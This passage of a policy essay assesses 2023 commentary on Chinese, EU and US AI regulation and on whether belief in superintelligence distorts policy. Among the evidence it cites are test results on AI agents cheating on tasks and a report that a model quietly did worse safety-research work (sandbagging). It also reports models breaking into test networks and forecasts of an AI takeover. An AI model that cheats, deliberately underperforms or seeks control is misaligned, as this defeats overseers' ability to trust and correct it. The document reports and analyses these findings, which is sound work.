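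By June 2026, China had more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI. The later ones cover subjects such as labels for AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses. Sheehan reports that each regulation reused and refined the tools of earlier ones. The clearest example is the registry, which the recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI rules all use. He also thinks the regulators have become much more competent. When they began meeting companies in 2022, they understood algorithms only crudely, and company representatives resorted to metaphors to explain them. After several years of designing tests and reading the results, the regulators know the technology far better, and enforcement has become more reasonable.

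By Sheehan's account, China has largely avoided the badly coordinated patchwork that he and O'Shaughnessy saw as the main danger. But Sheehan is applying a test he helped set, and his account leaves out what the rules cost companies. Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones while under the world's most burdensome AI rules, and Sheehan attributes this mainly to researchers, engineering and capital rather than to regulation. The Chinese case is therefore good evidence that an AI industry can grow under heavy regulation, but it cannot show that the industry would have grown more slowly under a different system.

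China has not passed the national AI law that Sheehan expected. In 2023, the Chinese government said it would begin preparing one, and Sheehan thought the narrow rules were groundwork for it. The joint commentary had been more cautious, saying only that the narrow rules "could" become building blocks. Three years later, Sheehan was contrasting China's approach with the EU's comprehensive law. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation, according to the news site ifeng.

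### The American mosaic

The United States had no broad AI law in 2023 and no series of binding national rules like China's. In *Reconciling the U.S. Approach to AI*, Pouget and O'Shaughnessy (2023) described U.S. policy as a mosaic of agency action and narrow legislation, and expected it to stay that way. Congress had funded research and tried to build government expertise, but had avoided new rules for private companies. That left federal agencies to reinterpret existing laws under guidance from successive administrations.

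Pouget and O'Shaughnessy found that agencies often failed to carry out even modest instructions. Congress had told the White House budget office to write guidance on the government's own use of AI, and by May 2023 the guidance was more than a year late. Agencies that ignored such requirements faced little pressure to comply. Some also had a reason to move slowly, since the next administration might drop the policy.

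Most of this has held up. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law. It did pass a narrow law in 2025, the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. An executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary programme for testing powerful models before release.

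Pouget and O'Shaughnessy were less successful in saying where to look for regulatory action. They pointed to federal agencies, which have had less room to reinterpret old statutes since *Loper Bright*. Some of the most important binding rules for large AI developers have come instead from states such as California and New York. The article mentioned state rules, but only briefly.

### Who decides, and who has to obey

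The number of AI laws a country has may matter less than who enforces them and against whom. O'Shaughnessy made much of this argument in May 2023. China's draft rules on generative AI included privacy protections, a ban on discrimination and a way for people to complain. All of these also appear in documents meant to support democratic values, and the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had similar principles. But the Chinese draft also required content to reflect "Socialist Core Values", and at only 2,300 characters it left regulators to decide what most of its terms meant.

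O'Shaughnessy concluded that the same principles can protect citizens or an authoritarian state, depending on the institutions that apply them. He therefore wanted lawmakers to let the public see how regulators use their discretion. He also noted that the draft applied only to private companies, although policing and surveillance are among the most consequential uses of AI.

The table compares the hiring tool with a public chatbot in China on some of these points.

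| | Hiring tool under the AI Act | Public chatbot under China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The developer assesses itself | The developer tests the model, and regulators decide whether it can go ahead |
| Who settles the details | Private standards bodies, subject to review by the Commission | Regulators, partly through standards that companies and researchers help to shape |
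| Use by government | Covered, with a deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities | Not covered in the April 2023 draft |

None of these differences follows from the number of laws. If China put all its rules into a single statute but kept the same regulator, tests and vague duties, a chatbot developer in Beijing would notice little change. The EU could likewise split the AI Act into separate laws on hiring, credit and policing and still let most developers assess themselves.

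O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan note that neither regime is purely horizontal or vertical, but this does not fully answer the objection, because a mixture of the two can also be strict or lax, and open or secretive. They recognized that vague rules give Chinese regulators power over companies, and that the best choice depends on a country's institutions. But they treated these points as background to the choice between broad and narrow laws, although regulators' power and a country's institutions often matter more than that choice to someone subject to an AI system.

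The EU's use of one broad law helps to explain its delays. The AI Act gave hiring, education, credit and law enforcement common requirements and a common starting date, so when the standards were late, legislators postponed the duties for all of them. With separate laws, a rule on hiring could have started as soon as its own standards were ready.

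## Whether belief in superintelligence distorts policy

The European and Chinese rules deal mostly with systems that people already use. In September 2023, O'Shaughnessy wrote about a different concern, that leaders would make policy for machines nobody had built.

O'Shaughnessy claims that superintelligence is speculative, because the belief that it will arrive soon depends on doubtful technical assumptions. He also claims that acting on this belief does harm. This second claim could be true even if superintelligence were close, since a badly designed licensing rule would still hurt small companies.

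### The technical case three years on

He gave five main reasons for doubting that superintelligence was near:

1. Adding data and computing power has improved AI, but the trend may stall, as many earlier trends in machine learning did.
2. High-quality text and money may run short.
3. Current methods are unreliable. Models invent basic facts, answer simple questions erratically and cope badly with unfamiliar events.
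4. Impressive results on some tasks do not show general intelligence.
5. People remain central to supposed discoveries by AI.

Later events have weakened his claim about discoveries the most. In 2023, he credited the scientists who had recast old problems in forms that AI could handle. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest way to connect every point in a network. It makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention", as Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

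Asking which people contributed to an announced AI result is still worthwhile. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 of its AI agents had found a new enzyme system. A scientist who had worked with a Copenhagen team told CNN that the team had shared essentially the same unpublished finding with the company's model. He or she also said that people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

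The warning that progress might stall was reasonable, but so far it has been wrong. As late as July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) cited evidence of a recent slowdown. Fourteen months later, according to Live Science, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. O'Shaughnessy expected further progress to need new techniques as well as more data and computation, and he was partly right. One such technique lets a model compute for longer before it answers.

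El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that returns were diminishing. Annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any exam shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

Companies have not run short of money either. O'Shaughnessy doubted that they could sustain rising costs at a time when they were adding hundreds of millions of dollars to their training budgets. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and Fortune reports that they plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. The spending could still prove unsustainable. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web, meaning they spend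 more cash than they take in.

His point about reliability has held up best, although the problem has changed. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, the rate ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In November, OpenAI reported that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented it as research on making AI more capable.

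O'Shaughnessy treated unreliability as a sign that AI was far from superintelligence. Inventing facts does make a model less useful, but a model that has learned to game its graders becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, so that kind of unreliability no longer supports his conclusion.

He was also right that success on some tasks does not prove general intelligence, but his main example, that massive investments in self-driving vehicles had "yet to pay off", has weakened. Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, though its cars use systems specialised for driving. The range of a single general-purpose model is more striking. GPT-6.2 Astra produced the spanning-tree algorithm and also broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network. Nobody has shown that such a model can lead an organisation,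 which he expected to be among the hardest abilities to replicate.

### Does superintelligence distract from present harms?

In the other half of the commentary, O'Shaughnessy poses three questions for policymakers. The first is whether concern about superintelligence diverts resources from "evolutionary challenges", his term for AI problems that continue older ones, such as privacy, bias, reliability and economic disruption. He writes that governments could in theory work on both, but that in practice their attention, money and political capital are limited.

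His main example is the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with leading AI developers in 2023. They applied only to "models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a limit that OpenAI and other companies had lobbied for. He thought this largely freed companies from responsibility for the products they were about to sell, even as many of them laid off their "responsible AI" teams. He saw the same pattern in the congressional testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who proposed a licensing scheme that was "not for what these models are capable of today" and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

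The limit in the commitments came to matter less because the leading models on sale in 2026 are all far beyond the 2023 frontier. Altman's testimony shows that an executive may be comfortable discussing hypothetical systems, but not that senators would otherwise have passed a law on privacy or copyright.

This worry is a version of the distraction argument, which holds that attention to superintelligence or extinction risk takes attention and resources away from AI's present harms. The argument remains popular among people who take long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), for example, warns that outsized attention to superintelligence undermines the governance of models that already need it.

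Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

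The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests distraction, but the adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger, with 4,800 people, and showed no such effect.

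Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. According to the argument, such talk is distracting because it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.

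Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of existential risk drives investment in AI, gives executives more influence over policy or distracts politicians from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives in industries such as tobacco dominated policy debates long before such talk, usually by playing risks down. Politicians also kept working on present harms. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction claims "largely unsupported", although they accept that some distraction is possible.

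Their examples show that present harms still receive attention. But the distraction argument is that these harms receive less attention than they otherwise would, which is harder to disprove.

The experiments have a similar limit because survey respondents can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, while a committee with one afternoon for a hearing has to choose its questions. Companies also lobby committees. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also think the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open how institutions set agendas, allocate funding and direct regulators' attention.

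The best argument that distraction occurs at that level concerns international meetings. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed 167 papers, a substantial group of them on bias and discrimination, and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories. They contrast this evidence with Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, where they say speculative catastrophes took priority. But their review measures what researchers wrote about, and they describe the two agendas without analysing them as systematically.

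In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 684 proposed and enacted federal AI documents from January 2020 to January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or exposure of private information | 184 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
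| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Fear of rogue AI does not dominate the federal agenda, and state governments seem even less interested. Migineishvili (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied reports by 18 state AI committees and found that none gave attention to AI pursuing its own goals. The low count for inequality supports O'Shaughnessy's concern that economic harms get neglected, but belief in superintelligence is an unlikely cause because officials so rarely write about it. However, these counts give a major executive order the same weight as a forgotten bill, so a few influential documents could still have distorted priorities.

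### Export controls and licences

O'Shaughnessy also asked whether leaders were using poorly understood fears to justify measures with serious drawbacks. One of the two measures he had in mind was the set of American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. He thought the Biden administration had so far balanced their benefits against the danger of worsening a great-power conflict, but that a belief in imminent superintelligence could lead it to adopt extreme policies.

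The restrictions have since grown. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies have needed licences since 19 November 2026 for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This fits O'Shaughnessy's prediction, but ordinary rivalry explains it about as well, because a government that considered AI merely useful to armies and industry would have much the same reason to keep the chips from a competitor.

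The other measure would have required developers to obtain a government licence before training an advanced model. He expected this to favour large companies over small ones and open-source developers. California's SB 1047 did not go that far, but Governor Newsom vetoed it for reasons close to O'Shaughnessy's, saying that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller models that might be just as disruptive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related point that policy interest on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument for existential risk.

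The United States has instead moved towards giving the government access to models before release. Under Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing, officials can examine leading models up to 30 days before the public gets them. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

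O'Shaughnessy feared a licence before training, which would require officials to guess what a model will be able to do. This arrangement instead gives them a finished model to test before release, and it does not affect small developers whose models are well behind the leaders. It can still be costly and arbitrary, as it was for Anthropic.

Demonstrated abilities probably did more than hypothetical ones to bring about the June 2026 order. In April, a model took over the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra could compromise the institute's hardest network at a median cost of $168. Belief in superintelligence is an unlikely motive for the order, since Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press. It is hard to be sure because the administration has refused to release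 information about the testing programme.

### Who takes part

Finally, O'Shaughnessy asks whether fear of superintelligence shuts people out of policymaking. If leaders see AI as an urgent security matter, he argues, they will make decisions in forums such as the National Security Council and the G7, which exclude most poorer countries and the civil society groups that know most about AI's effects on civil rights. He notes that Britain organised its summit around "safety" rather than democracy, privacy, labour or human rights.

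The summits soon became more than a forum for rich countries worried about catastrophe. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. A longer agenda does not, however, guarantee anyone influence.

The US government has moved closer to what O'Shaughnessy feared. In October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. But security was already prominent. Hung and colleagues found that 415 of their 684 documents mentioned national security, compared with 170 for health care and social assistance and 93 for finance. Only 38 mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, so most of this interest in security must have had other sources, such as defence and competition with China. Civil society groups would probably have struggled to get into these discussions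 even if nobody had mentioned superintelligence.

### What would count as evidence

O'Shaughnessy wrote that perhaps "evidence will emerge that superintelligence is more than just science fiction". Until then, he wanted leaders to protect work on problems that would matter however AI developed.

The strongest recent challenge to that position comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback and has just joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026, he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin,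 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Hype does not explain Christiano's forecast very well, because he wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He had also long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). But his percentages are personal judgements that nobody can check as rigorously as a mathematical proof.

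Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a more current version of O'Shaughnessy's outlook. Like him, they think people and organisations largely determine how AI affects society. They expect slow institutional change to limit how fast this happens, and they want those institutions reformed. But they call AI "transformative" and take seriously the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves. They favour many kinds of defence, especially societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their case for better institutions doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, so it holds even though his technical predictions failed.

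They and Christiano disagree about whether those human limits would hold. A hospital may take years to adopt even a good new diagnostic system, but that delay offers little protection against a system that can break into the hospital's network.

O'Shaughnessy's rule of waiting for evidence has another weakness. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was criticizing a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of AI doomsday, but his objection also applies to O'Shaughnessy's rule. Waiting for certainty would have been a poor way to decide between NASA's managers and engineers before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while the engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

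Most of the evidence O'Shaughnessy asked for now exists. No system yet surpasses people in virtually all domains, but AI that solves famous mathematical problems and breaks into hardened networks has made superintelligence a reasonable subject for policy. Price's principle justifies attention and research, which take fairly few resources. It does not show that the benefits of a particular export control or licence outweigh its drawbacks. O'Shaughnessy was right to ask about those drawbacks, but he never said how likely superintelligence would have to be to justify accepting them.
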